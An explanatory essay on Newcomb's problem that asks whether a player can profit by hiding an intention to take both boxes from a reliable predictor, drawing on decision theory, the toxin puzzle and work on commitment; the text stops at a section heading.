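# Can a player outwit a predictor by concealing what they intend to do?

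## The predictor, the player and what could be concealed

Newcomb's problem is a thought experiment in decision theory, the study of how an agent should choose. A player faces a transparent box that holds $1,000 and an opaque box that holds either $1,000,000 or nothing. The player may take only the opaque box (one-boxing) or both boxes (two-boxing), and keeps the contents of whatever is taken. A predictor has already studied the player and forecast the choice. The predictor put the million in the opaque box if the forecast was one-boxing and left the box empty if it was two-boxing. The player knows these rules and knows that the predictor is usually right, but does not know the forecast.

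| | Predictor expected one box | Predictor expected both boxes |
|---|---|---|
| Player takes one box | $1,000,000 | $0 |
| Player takes both boxes | $1,001,000 | $1,000 |

The lower left cell is the outcome that gives a player a reason to deceive the predictor. To reach it, a player has to convince the predictor that they will take only one box, then take both. Concealment means anything a player who will take both boxes does to try to get a one-box prediction.

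William Newcomb, a Californian physicist, devised the problem. It reached the philosopher Robert Nozick through a mutual friend at a cocktail party, according to Slate's *Thinking Inside the Boxes* (2002). Nozick wrote about it in his dissertation and published it in 1969. He noticed that people split almost evenly over the answer, and that many on each side thought the other was being silly.

The order of events matters to anyone hoping to cheat. Radford Neal's *When to Take One Box, When to Take Two* (2026) describes a facility with two rooms. In the first, the predictor examines the player, perhaps measuring height or scanning the brain, without disturbing how the player thinks. After the player leaves, the predictor makes a forecast from the examination and perhaps from the player's history, then fills the boxes. Nobody can change their contents after that. The player then enters the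 second room, with pencil and paper and plenty of time to think, and chooses. The predictor is part of the ordinary physical world and cannot see the future, and the player is free to reconsider in the second room and reach a new conclusion.

So a player who conceals their intention has to finish deceiving the predictor by the end of the examination, and collects the reward later. Nothing the player thinks in the second room can change what is in the opaque box.

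### The case for each choice

Two-boxers argue that by the time the player chooses, the million is either in the opaque box or it isn't. In both cases, as the table's two columns show, taking both boxes pays $1,000 more than taking one. Decision theorists call an option that does better in every case dominant. Nozick imagined a friend standing behind the boxes who can see into the opaque one. The friend may not speak, but the player knows the friend would advise taking both boxes, whatever the friend sees.

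One-boxers point out that most people who take both boxes find the opaque one empty, while most who take only the opaque box leave with a million. They argue that the player has no reason to expect to be different.

Each argument belongs to a general theory. Under causal decision theory (CDT), one should choose the act whose causal effects have the highest expected value, which is the average value of the possible outcomes weighted by their probabilities. Under evidential decision theory (EDT), one should choose the act with the highest expected value given that one performs it, so what the act reveals about things it does not cause also counts. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Decision Theory* illustrates the difference with a coin of unknown bias. Heads on the first toss is evidence that the second will land heads too, because it suggests that the coin favours heads, but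 the first toss does not affect the second.

The two theories come apart in the arithmetic. Write R for the predictor's accuracy, the probability that the forecast is right. On EDT, taking one box is good evidence of a full box, so the player uses R itself as the probability of finding the million:

- one box: R × $1,000,000
- both boxes: (1 − R) × $1,001,000 + R × $1,000, which comes to $1,000 + (1 − R) × $1,000,000

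If the predictor is right with probability R = 0.9, the expected payoff is $900,000 for one-boxing and $101,000 for two-boxing. One-boxing has the higher expected payoff whenever R × 1,000,000 exceeds 1,000 + (1 − R) × 1,000,000, which means whenever R > 0.5005.

Under causal decision theory (CDT), the player starts with some probability p that the opaque box is already full, and the choice cannot change p. Taking only the opaque box is worth p × $1,000,000, and taking both boxes is worth $1,000 more, whatever the value of R. When one-boxers point to their winnings, causal decision theorists reply that the set-up rewards irrational people, and that even a one-boxer who won $1,000,000 would have received $1,000 more by taking both.

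The threshold is low enough that a predictor barely better than a coin toss makes the theories disagree. It equals one half plus the small prize divided by twice the large one. Because it depends only on the ratio of the prizes, *A causal modeling perspective on decision theory* (2026) can state the whole problem with just a "small sum" and a "large sum" of money. Nozick doubted that this would trouble anyone in practice, since he presumed that everybody would take both boxes at an accuracy of 0.6. Neal thinks he was wrong, and points out that philosophers now routinely discuss the problem with a predictor who is right 90% of the time. That error rate matters for concealment because a player can still hope to be among the one in ten whom the predictor gets wrong.

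### What the predictor might be reading

Whether a player can hide anything depends on what the predictor looks at. There are at least four possibilities, all of which occur in poker.

Suppose a card player with a worthless hand decides to bet as if it were strong. She hides her present intention to bluff behind a still face, so an opponent who reads only intentions learns nothing. A second opponent has played against her for years and knows that she often bluffs when she is last to bet. He is reading a disposition, a standing tendency to choose in a certain way, which she had before she saw her cards or intended anything. A third has noticed that she bets a little faster when she bluffs. He doesn't know why, but an outward sign is useful as long as it goes along with the choice. Her brother knows her decision procedure, the whole method by which she gets from a situation to a choice, including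 any plan to deceive. He knows that she plays honestly for an hour so that the table will believe her when she finally bluffs, and he isn't misled by the still face because he expects that too.

Online poker players can still be read even though nobody sees their faces. Companies collect and trade "hand histories", records of who bet what, from the poker sites. *Beyond Chance?* used such records and found that the players with the best results in one period tended to have the best results in the next. This finding is about winnings, not bluffing, but it shows that the records capture something stable about a player even though nobody sees the player's intentions.

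In Newcomb's problem, the player's present intention seems to be the least reliable basis for a prediction. The player may not have formed one yet in the examination room, and can abandon it in the second room. The philosopher Peter Slezak proposed making the prediction closer to the choice, using a brain recording that detects a decision some 350 to 400 milliseconds before the person is aware of it. Neal finds this ridiculous as a version of the problem, and it's hard to disagree, because the player was supposed to have ample time to think and this leaves less than half a second between forecast and choice.

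Dispositions are more stable than intentions. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry describes a person who prepares for the problem by cultivating a disposition to one-box, which leads first to the forecast and later to the choice itself. There is also a little evidence that past choices reveal such dispositions. In 1992 the psychologists Eldar Shafir and Amos Tversky told 40 people that a computer program had forecast their choice in a small-stakes Newcomb problem from their answers to earlier questions. The program did not exist, but Shafir and Tversky later found a simple rule, based on those answers, that would have correctly predicted 70% of the one-boxers and 71% of the two-boxers. They picked the rule using the same 40 people they tested it on, so the true figure is probably lower, as Neal remarks. Even an accuracy of 51% would exceed the 0.5005 threshold.

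The outward signs a predictor uses can be even more ordinary. Neal's own predictor sorts people into categories, for example those who were born in North America, have never taken a philosophy course, stand under 180 cm and have a brain volume above 1,300 cubic centimetres, and checks how often people in each category have taken one box. Height presumably has little to do with why anyone one-boxes, but it can still help the forecast, and a player who doesn't know that it counts will not think of disguising it. Even when people do try to mislead with their bodies, they may fool a novice but have little success against a practised predictor. In *Stepovers and Signal Detection*, an experiment on footballers' feints, highly skilled players were only slightly better than less skilled ones at judging genuine moves but considerably better at judging deceptive ones.

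The remaining thing the player might conceal is its decision procedure. *Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness* (2026) describes a simplified case in which the player is a learning program and the predictor directly reads its policy, the probability p that it will take one box. A predictor with accuracy α forecasts one-boxing with probability p × (2α − 1) + (1 − α). If p is zero, the program is certain to take both boxes, and the chance of a mistaken forecast is 1 − α. This error comes entirely from the predictor's unreliability, and the program can't add to it because the predictor reads the same policy that the program acts on.

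With human players, the closest equivalent would be a predictor who simulates the player's thoughts in detail. Some philosophers go further and treat the decision procedure itself as what the player chooses. *Newcomb's Problem*, an online article, explains that on functional decision theory and related theories, the output of the player's decision algorithm bears on both the prediction and the act, and the player should consider both when choosing.

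### Two conditions for a genuine Newcomb problem

Neal lists thirteen conditions that a situation must meet to count as Newcomb's problem. Most are routine details, but two determine what a player who conceals their intentions can claim without turning the situation into a different problem.

One requirement is equal accuracy, meaning that the predictor must be right about one-boxers as often as about two-boxers. A high overall success rate isn't enough, because if almost everyone took both boxes, a predictor could achieve it by forecasting two-boxing every time. The philosopher Robert Stalnaker recalled that when he first heard the problem, he assumed this was so and saw no puzzle in a predictor with a 90% record. He was mistaken about how people choose, but a predictor that always forecast two-boxing would be right about every two-boxer and wrong about every one-boxer. The opaque box would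 always be empty, so a player's choice would be no evidence about its contents.

A predictor may need a contrived strategy to meet this condition. Neal gives the example of a population in which 80% of people belong to a group where 5% one-box, and 20% belong to a group where 55% do. A predictor who goes with the majority in each group correctly predicts 73% of one-boxers and 89% of two-boxers. To make these rates equal, the predictor forecasts one-boxing for everyone in the small group and for about 14% of the large group, chosen at random. The predictor is then right for 77% of both one-boxers and two-boxers.

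The problem as stated includes some lucky two-boxers, even with equal accuracy. If R is 0.9, the predictor wrongly forecasts one box for one two-boxer in ten, who leaves with $1,001,000.

Neal's other condition is that nothing the player privately knows should give good reason to think that the predictor's accuracy in this particular case differs from R, whichever choice the player makes. Knowing that one lives in Paris or has a headache is harmless, but knowing something that marks one out as an exception is not. Neal uses a story by Christopher Viger and colleagues about a game show with an oracle named Cassandra, who is right 99% of the time. Cassandra asks one contestant only whether she is a graduate student in philosophy. She is, and her fellow students scoff at anyone who takes just one box. Before choosing, this contestant can work out that Cassandra expected her to take both boxes,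 and so that the opaque box is empty. The usual conflict between EDT and CDT then disappears, because she should take both boxes on either theory.

A player with a ruse that is known to work is in the opposite position, because she can work out that the opaque box is full. The forecast is then certain to be right if she takes one box and certain to be wrong if she takes both, whereas Neal's condition requires it to be right with probability R in each case. Under EDT, the expected payoff is now $1,000,000 for one box and $1,001,000 for both, so a follower of EDT takes both boxes, as everyone else does. The player may well get rich this way, but she is no longer facing Newcomb's problem, so her win isn't evidence about how to choose in it.

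EDT can also agree with CDT when the player uses no ruse. The philosopher Arif Ahmed considered a predictor who relies only on whatever causes the player's first inclination. A player who has noticed that inclination already has the evidence, so the final choice adds no evidence about what is in the box, and EDT gives the same advice as CDT. A predictor with so little information, facing a player with ordinary self-knowledge, doesn't create a genuine Newcomb problem.

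Neal calls private knowledge the biggest threat to his condition, since everybody knows a vast amount about themselves that no examination would reveal. But his calculations suggest that merely being unusual does little to make a player an exception. In one of them, the predictor is right 70% of the time overall, and the player has a trait that the predictor ignores and only a fifth of people share. If the player starts out with no idea how the trait affects people's choices, they should put the predictor's accuracy in their own case at about 56%, which is well below 70% but still comfortably above 50.05%. Such doubts are harder to sustain when the predictor is more accurate. If its record is 99.99%, the player would have to belong to a very select group of exceptions.

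A ruse that works does more damage than an odd trait because the player knows which way the predictor has erred. A player who only hopes the ruse will work doesn't know this. Neal imagines a player who, while deliberating, thinks of what seems a clever and unusual argument for taking both boxes, and concludes that the predictor cannot have foreseen it. If the predictor uses narrow enough categories, such cleverness may be quite common among people of the player's type. Tricks may be common too, since the predictor's record covers people who have already played, and some of them may well have had the same plan.

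## The argument that concealment either breaks the predictor or is foreseen

The possibility that earlier players had the same plan points to a general argument against concealment:

1. A player who takes both boxes gains from concealment only when the predictor forecasts one box, and that forecast is then wrong.
2. So if concealment usually works, the predictor is usually wrong about the players who use it, and is not reliable about them.
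3. If the predictor is reliable about such players, its forecast already allows for their plan to deceive, and they usually find the opaque box empty.
4. A player might instead let the choice depend on the forecast. There may then be no correct forecast to make, so no predictor could be reliable about that player.
5. Concealment therefore cannot be expected to pay against a predictor who is reliable about the players who attempt it.

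Newcomb seems to have thought something similar. In *What does Newcomb's paradox teach us?* (2010), Wolpert and Benford recall that Newcomb, with whom Benford had worked, said he would just take the opaque box because he saw no point in fighting a God-like being.

Much of the argument is true by definition. A ruse that works produces a wrong forecast, so a predictor that usually falls for ruses is unreliable about the people who use them. The phrase "about such players" is the doubtful part. In the second room, a player knows only the predictor's record with players in general, and a predictor could be right about nine people in ten while usually being wrong about the few who set out to deceive it. Whether a player could exploit this depends on how often a ruse has to work and how many players could have one that does.

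### How often a ruse has to work

Write s for the success rate of concealment, the probability that the predictor forecasts one box for a concealing two-boxer. The concealer collects $1,001,000 with probability s and $1,000 otherwise, which gives an expected payoff of

s × $1,001,000 + (1 − s) × $1,000 = $1,000 + s × $1,000,000.

An honest one-boxer expects R × $1,000,000. The concealer therefore does better only if

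s > R − 0.001.

If a predictor is right 90% of the time, a player who hides a plan to take both boxes does better than an honest one-boxer only if the ruse works more than 89.9% of the time. Without a ruse, a two-boxer has a 10% chance of being forecast to take one box, and an expected payoff of $101,000. Doubling that chance raises the expected payoff to $201,000, and reducing the predictor to tossing a coin raises it to $501,000, but the one-boxer expects $900,000. The player therefore has to mislead the predictor about as reliably as the predictor normally gets people right, rather than just become unreadable. Reducing the predictor to guesswork beats honest one-boxing only if the predictor is normally right less than 50.1% of the time.

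The 0.001 in the inequality is the small prize divided by the large one, so the required success rate falls when the prizes are closer in size. In *Newcomb's Paradox and the Direction of Causation* (1977), the philosopher J. L. Mackie cut the large prize to $10,000 because he was not sure that winning a million would do a person any good. With that prize, a concealer facing a 90% predictor needs to succeed only a little more than 80% of the time.

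All this compares concealment with honest one-boxing. For someone who will take both boxes anyway, concealment can succeed less often and still be worthwhile, because each percentage point added to s is worth $10,000 to them. Such a person may do well to try even a mediocre ruse, though they would have done better, on average, as a one-boxer.

### How many deceivers a good record can hide

Suppose the predictor is right about 90% of two-boxers, and that some of them have a trick that fools it 95% of the time. If these players make up a share f of all two-boxers, those who fool the predictor with the trick make up 0.95 × f. The predictor is wrong about only 10% of two-boxers, so f can be at most 0.10 / 0.95, or about 10.5%.

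Even that figure requires the predictor to be right about every other two-boxer. If it misreads 5% of the others, successful deceivers can be at most 5.6% of the total. The maximum falls as accuracy rises, to about 1.05% at 99% accuracy and roughly one two-boxer in 9,500 at 99.99%.

So a predictor's good record does not show that concealment never works. Players with a trick that fools the predictor 95% of the time expect $951,000 each, more than the $900,000 an honest one-boxer expects, and the predictor can still be right 90% of the time if such players are rare. Neal remarks that a player facing a predictor with 90% accuracy might well suppose that they have an unusual characteristic, shared by less than a tenth of the population, that makes the general record irrelevant to them.

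But the same calculation works against a player who merely has a plan. Suppose that 30% of two-boxers try a ruse. The average success rate of these players cannot exceed 0.10 / 0.30, or one third, and their average payoff cannot exceed about $334,000. Ruses can beat one-boxing on average only if fewer than about 11% of two-boxers use them. A concealer must therefore believe both that their trick works and that few other two-boxers have one like it. The second belief is hard to justify because the lower left cell of the payoff table is so obviously attractive.

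A trick that no past player has tried would escape this limit, because the record covers only what past players did, but there would be no evidence that it works.

### Does the forecast already allow for the plan?

A predictor can allow for a plan to deceive without detecting the deception, because it only has to get the final act right. If it had noticed that people who loudly promise to take one box usually take both, it would predict that they would take both, even without knowing that they were trying to deceive it.

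Neal expects that much of a predictor's skill would come from anticipating which decision method each player will use, rational or not. One such method is to appear to be a one-boxer and then take both boxes. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson goes further in *The Ghost in the Quantum Turing Machine* (2013). He calls forecasting the choice "you-complete", meaning that a reliable predictor would need a simulation so detailed that it amounted to another copy of the player. That copy would also have the player's plan. A predictor that is right only three times in four would not need such a simulation, though, and a cruder method is less sure to account for every plan.

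"Reliable" could also mean more than one thing here. *Perfect Prediction Equilibrium* (2014) distinguishes a forecast that is merely correct from one that would also have been correct if the player had chosen differently. Suppose a player takes one box and wins $1,000,000. If the forecast was merely correct, taking both boxes would have proved it wrong and won her $1,001,000. If it was correct in the stronger sense, the predictor would have foreseen that choice too, and she would have won $1,000.

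The premise that a reliable predictor allows for the plan requires the stronger sense of "reliable", but a list of past successes shows directly only that forecasts matched what people actually did. A concealer is betting that the forecasts would have been wrong if the one-boxers had behaved like her. The list can still be evidence that her plan will fail, if it includes many people who looked like one-boxers in the examination room and then took both boxes, and the predictor was right about most of them.

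Wolpert and Benford prove something stricter about a player who claims that the choice is completely hidden. Let z be the probability that the player takes both boxes, and let the predictor have the same accuracy R for either choice. The four possible combinations then have these probabilities:

| | Player takes both boxes | Player takes one box |
|---|---|---|
| Predictor expected both boxes | R × z | (1 − R) × (1 − z) |
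| Predictor expected one box | (1 − R) × z | R × (1 − z) |

If the choice is completely hidden, the forecast carries no information about it, so the odds of two-boxing must be the same along both rows:

R × z / ((1 − R) × (1 − z)) = (1 − R) × z / (R × (1 − z)).

Cancelling z and 1 − z leaves R² = (1 − R)², which holds only when R is 0.5. So if a player's choice varies and is independent of the forecast, the predictor cannot do better than chance. The exception is a player who always does the same thing, because z or 1 − z is then zero and cannot be cancelled.

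Wolpert and Benford bring out the two-boxer's assumption by imagining that the predictor makes its "prediction" after the choice, perhaps even by trying to watch it. Two-boxing then looks sensible only to someone who thinks they can hide the choice so well that the predictor has to guess. On their view, one-boxers and two-boxers are playing different games, and Newcomb's question is badly posed because it doesn't specify which game is meant.

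Neal rejects this diagnosis because a game in which forecast and choice are unconnected drops the feature that defines Newcomb's problem. Two-boxers need to claim only that the choice has no causal influence on the forecast, which is compatible with a strong statistical connection between the two. This seems right, since an ordinary two-boxer can fully expect to find the opaque box empty and still want the extra $1,000. But the proof does count against a player who says that nobody could predict what they will do.

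### When no forecast is correct

The remaining premise concerns players whose choice depends on the forecast. With two possible forecasts and two possible choices, there are four ways a player could respond:

| Player's rule | Choice if the forecast is one box | Choice if the forecast is both boxes | Correct forecast | Payoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always take one box | One box | One box | One box | $1,000,000 if the forecast is correct, $0 if not |
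| Always take both boxes | Both boxes | Both boxes | Both boxes | $1,000 if the forecast is correct, $1,001,000 if not |
| Follow the forecast | One box | Both boxes | Either | $1,000,000 or $1,000 |
| Oppose the forecast | Both boxes | One box | None | $1,001,000 or $0 |

Neal points out the last two possibilities in a version of the problem where both boxes are transparent. A player who takes one box if they see the million and both if they don't will make any forecast come true, and a player who does the reverse will make any forecast false. In each case the forecast causally affects the choice, unlike in the standard problem, where the player cannot see the forecast.

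A concealer takes both boxes whatever the forecast is, so two-boxing is the correct forecast, and the concealer tries to stop the predictor from finding it. Extra information could always help the predictor, for instance a letter in which the player explains the scheme to a friend. No letter would help with a contrarian player, who learns the forecast and does the opposite. A contrarian always takes the box that may hold the million dollars, but goes home with nothing whenever the forecast is two-boxing, because they then take only that box and it is empty. A concealer wants the predictor to make only one kind of error, which is to forecast one-boxing when the player will take both boxes.

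So it is true that some players leave the predictor without a correct forecast, but concealment alone doesn't turn anyone into such a player.

### The view that there is no right choice

Some philosophers think that a player who tries to outwit the predictor is really trying to outguess themselves. Their position is called "no-box" because they hold that neither choice is right.

Slezak (2005), in *Newcomb's Problem as Cognitive Illusion*, presents the predictor as a kind of mirror. To find the best move, the player has to consider what the predictor did, but the predictor forecast the very move the player is trying to find, so the reasoning is circular. On Slezak's account, the player seems to be competing with someone else but is playing against themselves. Slezak rejects schemes that separate the choice from an earlier commitment, such as the philosopher Simon Burgess's two-stage proposal,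 because a reliable predictor "will anticipate such a sneaky strategy".

Slezak states the difficulty as two claims: the player chooses the opposite of whatever the predictor forecasts, and the predictor forecasts whatever the player chooses. Together they imply that the player chooses the opposite of what the player chooses. He compares this to the Liar paradox, which arises from the sentence "This sentence is false."

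The contradiction is real, but it depends on the statement that the player does the opposite of the forecast, which Newcomb's problem doesn't require. Without that statement, there is no contradiction. A perfect predictor forecasts two-boxing, and the player takes both boxes and gets $1,000. A player who hoped to win more by concealing their intention would be disappointed, but that isn't a paradox. The argument also assumes that the predictor is always right, whereas the predictor in Slezak's own version of the problem is right only 95% of the time.

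His argument from self-knowledge is better. He cites Isaac Levi and Frederic Schick, who argued that people cannot assign probabilities to what they will decide while they are still deciding. They may be right, but the predictor is someone else, who finished working before the player entered the second room, and people often mispredict their own behaviour when a sibling would predict it correctly.

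Slezak names two earlier allies. Roy Sorensen (1987) traced the problem to instability in the player's choice, and Graham Priest (2002) argued that it is a rational dilemma, in which no one can meet all the demands of reason at once. Maitzen and Wilson's *Newcomb's Hidden Regress* (2003) contains the fullest argument that the problem is ill-formed. They think that no one even understands it.

Maitzen and Wilson begin with a player who sees the two boxes but has no belief about any predictor. This player should obviously take both, so it can't be Newcomb's problem yet. They then add the belief that a predictor has forecast how many boxes the player will take, and ask in which circumstances the player is supposed to take them. The answer has to be the circumstances in which the player believes that a predictor has forecast how many boxes the player will take. This repeats the phrase "how many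 boxes the player will take", so the same question arises again. Spelling out the answer in full produces an infinitely long description, which nobody can understand.

According to this argument, dropping the predictor and giving the player only the probabilities does not remove the circularity. A rational player will consider taking one box only if they accept that the box is likely to be full if they do. But that probability is undefined unless the player already gives one-boxing some chance.

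This seems to ask too much of a description. A predictor can forecast how many boxes a certain person will carry out of a certain room on Tuesday afternoon, and the player can understand that this has happened. The player's beliefs are among the causes of what happens in the room, but nobody has to list them to say which event the forecast is about. Voters understand that pollsters have forecast how they will vote, even when everyone has read the polls. As for the undefined probability, an undecided player can give one-boxing some chance before starting to reason about it. Maitzen and Wilson also accept that their argument makes the one-shot prisoner's dilemma incomprehensible. In this standard game, each of two players does better by betraying the other, although both would be better off if neither did. Most people who have studied the game would probably take the conclusion that it is incomprehensible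 as a sign that the argument contains a mistake.

### Could such a predictor exist?

Mackie concluded that the situation, as intended, is "of a kind that simply cannot occur". As Maitzen and Wilson summarise his reasoning, any conceivable explanation of the predictor's reliability makes the structure of the problem incoherent. For example, if the player's earlier character fixes the choice, Mackie thinks it is pointless to ask what the player should do. Neal notes that Mackie softens this claim where character only inclines a person one way. If the predictor instead cheats by changing the boxes' contents after the choice, the choice does affect what they contain, and everybody should take one box.

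The blog post *against newcomb* (2025), by thiagovscoelho, defends a similar conclusion with a dilemma. A player can know that the forecast will match the choice only through some mechanism that connects the two. If the mechanism works regardless of the player's deliberation, the player has nothing left to decide. If deliberation can still change the outcome, a deliberating player no longer knows that the forecast will match.

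The second half of the argument is its weak point. The people in the predictor's record also deliberated, and the predictor was still usually right about them. A chess player may know that her opponents have guessed her opening correctly four times out of five, but she still has to decide how to open.

Neal answers Mackie by not requiring near-perfect accuracy, which he agrees would need a predictor able to simulate thoughts. The two theories disagree at any accuracy above 50.05%, or 55% with Mackie's smaller prize. The predictor who sorts people into two groups exceeds both thresholds, reaching 77% without mysterious powers. Neal offers this as a reply to the philosopher José Luis Bermúdez, who had challenged anyone to describe a complete Newcomb problem and explain how a rational player could arrive at the required probabilities.

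The predictor would still need data on what people do with real money in front of them, which may differ from what they say they would do in a hypothetical Newcomb problem. Neal's way of getting this data is rather unscrupulous. The predictor tells a first batch of people that its accuracy is, say, 80%, backs this up with fake evidence, and counts how many in each group take one box. If the counts show that it can't reach 80%, it tries a lower figure on a new batch, and continues until the advertised accuracy is one it can achieve. From then on it can tell players the truth. Neal admits that the process might not find any achievable accuracy above 0.5005, though he sees little reason to expect that. He doesn't think anyone will run the scheme, given its cost and the ethical problems.

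The groups and percentages in his example are invented, so it isn't evidence of how predictable people are. But Mackie claimed that no conceivable situation fits the specification, and one clearly described situation is enough to refute that, provided the specification doesn't require near-perfect forecasts.

Neal's answer also leaves room for successful deception. If the predictor is 77% accurate, a ruse has to work only a little more than 76.9% of the time to beat honest one-boxing. Players whose ruse works 95% of the time could make up as much as 24% of all two-boxers without bringing the predictor's accuracy below 77%.

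## Intending one thing and then doing another

The simplest way to try to fool the predictor is to go through the examination intending to take one box, and then take both. This could mean several things. A player might only pretend, behaving like someone who will take one box while planning all along to take both. They might try to form a real intention to take one box while also planning to drop it later. Or they might honestly intend to take one box, with no plan to switch, and reconsider once the boxes are full.

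A player can pretend to intend to take one box, but this fools only a predictor who judges by outward behaviour. A predictor who could read intentions directly would find the plan to take both. A player who really intended to take one box and then switched would get past even this predictor, but it is unclear whether anyone can have that intention while planning to abandon it.

### The toxin puzzle

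In *The Toxin Puzzle*, Kavka (1983) imagined an eccentric billionaire who offers someone a vial of toxin that causes a day of painful illness but no lasting harm. The billionaire will pay $1,000,000 tomorrow morning if, at midnight tonight, the person intends to drink the toxin tomorrow afternoon. A mind-reading machine checks the intention. The money arrives hours before the time for drinking, and the person can then leave the vial alone. The puzzle grew out of Kavka's work on nuclear deterrence, where a government may have good reason to intend to retaliate, because the intention deters attacks, but no good reason to retaliate if an attack comes anyway.

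Suppose the person would pay $1,000 to avoid the day of illness. The outcomes are then worth:

| | Intends at midnight to drink | Does not intend to drink |
|---|---|---|
| Drinks | $999,000 | −$1,000 |
| Does not drink | $1,000,000 | $0 |

Adding $1,000 to every payoff in the toxin puzzle gives the payoffs of Newcomb's problem, with drinking in place of one-boxing. But the billionaire pays the person for intending to drink, whatever they do afterwards, whereas the predictor pays for an act it expects. The toxin puzzle should therefore be easier to cheat at, since nobody is trying to foresee a change of mind.

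Even so, there is a strong argument that a rational person can't win the money:

1. By the afternoon the money will either be in the account or not, so drinking will bring nothing but illness.
2. The person knows this at midnight and expects to act sensibly in the afternoon, so they expect not to drink.
3. Nobody can intend to do something while fully expecting not to do it.
4. So the person cannot intend at midnight to drink the toxin.

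Kavka thought that intentions resemble beliefs in this respect. Nobody could come to believe that the moon is made of cheese just because someone offered them a million dollars. An intention likewise has to rest on reasons for the act, and a prize for having the intention is not one. In *Intentions, Reasons, and Beliefs*, Mele (1992) writes that the person seems to have an excellent reason to intend to drink but no reason to drink. According to *So why can't you intend to drink the toxin?*, philosophers widely, though not universally, agree that ordinary rational agents could not form the intention.

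The second step is questionable, because not everyone expects to act sensibly. A stubborn man may know that he always does what he has resolved to do, even when it has become pointless. He can expect to drink the toxin, so he can intend to. But he will then probably drink it, so he gets his million but is ill for a day.

The same argument applies to a player who hopes to switch in Newcomb's problem. She believes that once the boxes are full, taking both is better. She expects to believe this in the second room too, so she expects to take both boxes and cannot sincerely intend to take one. However resolute she feels in the examination room, she is only pretending. A convinced one-boxer can form the intention, because she expects to have what she regards as a good reason for leaving the $1,000 behind. But she, like most people who can form it, doesn't want to switch.

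### Can a commitment make it rational to drink?

The philosopher David Gauthier thought that a rational person could win the million. He held that people should compare whole courses of action. Someone who intends to drink and then drinks ends up with the equivalent of $999,000, while someone who can't form the intention gets nothing, so forming the intention is rational. Gauthier argued that carrying it out is rational too, because in the afternoon a person should choose the best option compatible with a commitment that was worth making. If drinking is rational, a rational person can expect to drink and so can intend to.

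Kavka argues that a rational person cannot reach either outcome in the table's left column. Gauthier argues that a rational person can reach the one worth $999,000, by intending to drink and then drinking, but he agrees that a rational person cannot intend to drink, collect the money and then refuse.

Levy, in *On the Rationalist Solution to Gregory Kavka's Toxin Puzzle*, denies that a rational intention makes the intended act rational. One argument for that view treats the intention as a promise to oneself, and Levy replies that intending to do something doesn't amount to promising it. He also thinks Gauthier's argument from self-interest fails. It is hard to see what a person who already has the million would gain by making themselves ill. Being the sort of person who would drink is profitable at midnight, but this doesn't show that drinking is sensible in the afternoon. Two-boxers similarly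 argue that one-boxers' winnings don't show that one-boxing is rational.

Another philosopher, Michael Bratman, approached the puzzle by asking what plans are for. People have limited time to think, so it makes sense to leave a settled plan alone unless something relevant has changed. Someone who has decided to have one glass of wine at dinner is better off not reconsidering each time the waiter brings the bottle. Perhaps a habit of not reconsidering could also lead a person to drink the toxin as planned.

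Bratman thought that a person could not rationally intend to drink the toxin. He asked how the person would feel about the decision afterwards. A diner who planned to stop at one glass and has a second may well wish that she had kept to her plan, but someone who keeps the million and pours away the toxin will have no regrets. A rational planner can see at midnight that she ought to drop the plan to drink when the time comes, so she can't settle on it.

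If Bratman is wrong, and some people can rely on a habit of never reconsidering their plans, they can sincerely intend to take one box in Newcomb's problem. But the habit would also make them take one box, so a player couldn't use it to form the intention and then switch to taking both.

### Self-deception and arranged forgetting

A player could try to get around the obstacle by hiding the plan from herself. Suppose a week before the examination she hires a hypnotist to convince her that one-boxing is right and to make her forget that she hired him. She also seals the argument for two-boxing in an envelope, to open in the second room. During the examination she really intends to take one box, and expects to.

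The rules of Kavka's puzzle forbid hypnotists and deliberate forgetting. Newcomb's problem has no such rule, but its predictor may know the player's history. The hypnotist's bill, the envelope and the gap in the player's memory all exist before the forecast, and any of them would be a good reason to forecast two-boxing.

Without the envelope, the player is a convinced one-boxer, who expects $900,000 from a predictor with 90% accuracy. If the envelope makes her switch, she gains $1,000 from the second box. But it may also make the predictor suspicious, and each percentage point this takes off her chance of a one-box forecast costs her $10,000. The envelope is therefore worth packing only if it lowers that chance by less than a tenth of a percentage point, which is equivalent to the condition s > R − 0.001. If she reads the letter and isn't persuaded, she loses very little, because she takes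 one box and probably leaves with a million.

Self-deception without a hypnotist would be slower and harder to reverse. A player might spend months reading only the arguments for one-boxing, and then find that she still believes them in the second room. With or without a hypnotist, she has to give up accurate knowledge of her own plans, and she may have to leave the last decision to a letter she doesn't remember writing. That is a lot to give up for an extra $1,000 when staying deceived would already be worth $900,000 on average.

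### Committing before the forecast

Simon Burgess's 2004 proposal divides Newcomb's problem into two stages, before and after the predictor has gathered its information. In the first stage, the player can still influence whether the million goes into the opaque box, and Burgess advises committing to one-boxing. In the second stage it is too late for that, and he thinks the evidence supports taking both boxes. Burgess (2012), in *Newcomb's problem and its conditional evidence*, compares the problem to the toxin puzzle, because in both cases a person can have a reason to intend something without having a reason to do it.

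Slezak regards the proposal as a "futile attempt to outwit the Predictor" by separating the commitment from the choice. He compares it to a story told by W. Somerset Maugham, in which a servant meets Death in the market at Baghdad and flees to Samarra. Death had been surprised to see him in Baghdad, because they had an appointment that night in Samarra.

Burgess holds that the brain state the predictor examines is a cause of both the forecast and the player's later decision. Slezak replies that if the brain state is the decision itself, it comes too late to cause the forecast, unless causes can work backwards in time. If it comes before the decision, there is a gap in which the player might decide differently. Slezak thinks the problem rules out this gap, since a reliable predictor would not rely on the wrong brain state.

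This seems too strict. Weather forecasters are often right even though they work from an earlier state of the atmosphere, and an earlier state of the brain could likewise be good evidence. The player needs some gap to think in the second room at all. But Slezak is right that a gap isn't enough for a successful ruse. The player also has to use it to reach a decision the predictor did not expect.

Burgess insists that he does not advise players to commit to one box and then switch. Slezak understandably took him to be recommending a trick, because Burgess gives the player a reason to make the commitment but no reason to keep it later. This brings back the toxin puzzle, since a player who accepts all of Burgess's account knows in the first stage what she will think in the second, and that knowledge may prevent her from sincerely committing.

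She could avoid this difficulty by making a commitment that left her no later decision to make. The philosopher Wolfgang Schwarz understands commitment this way, as turning one's future self into an automaton that is sure to one-box. He considers it uncontroversial that anyone who can do this before the forecast should. It is also the right choice under causal decision theory, because an early commitment can affect what the predictor does. But this isn't concealment, since the player takes one box, as the predictor expected, and gives up the $1,000.

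### Whether a change of mind is foreseeable

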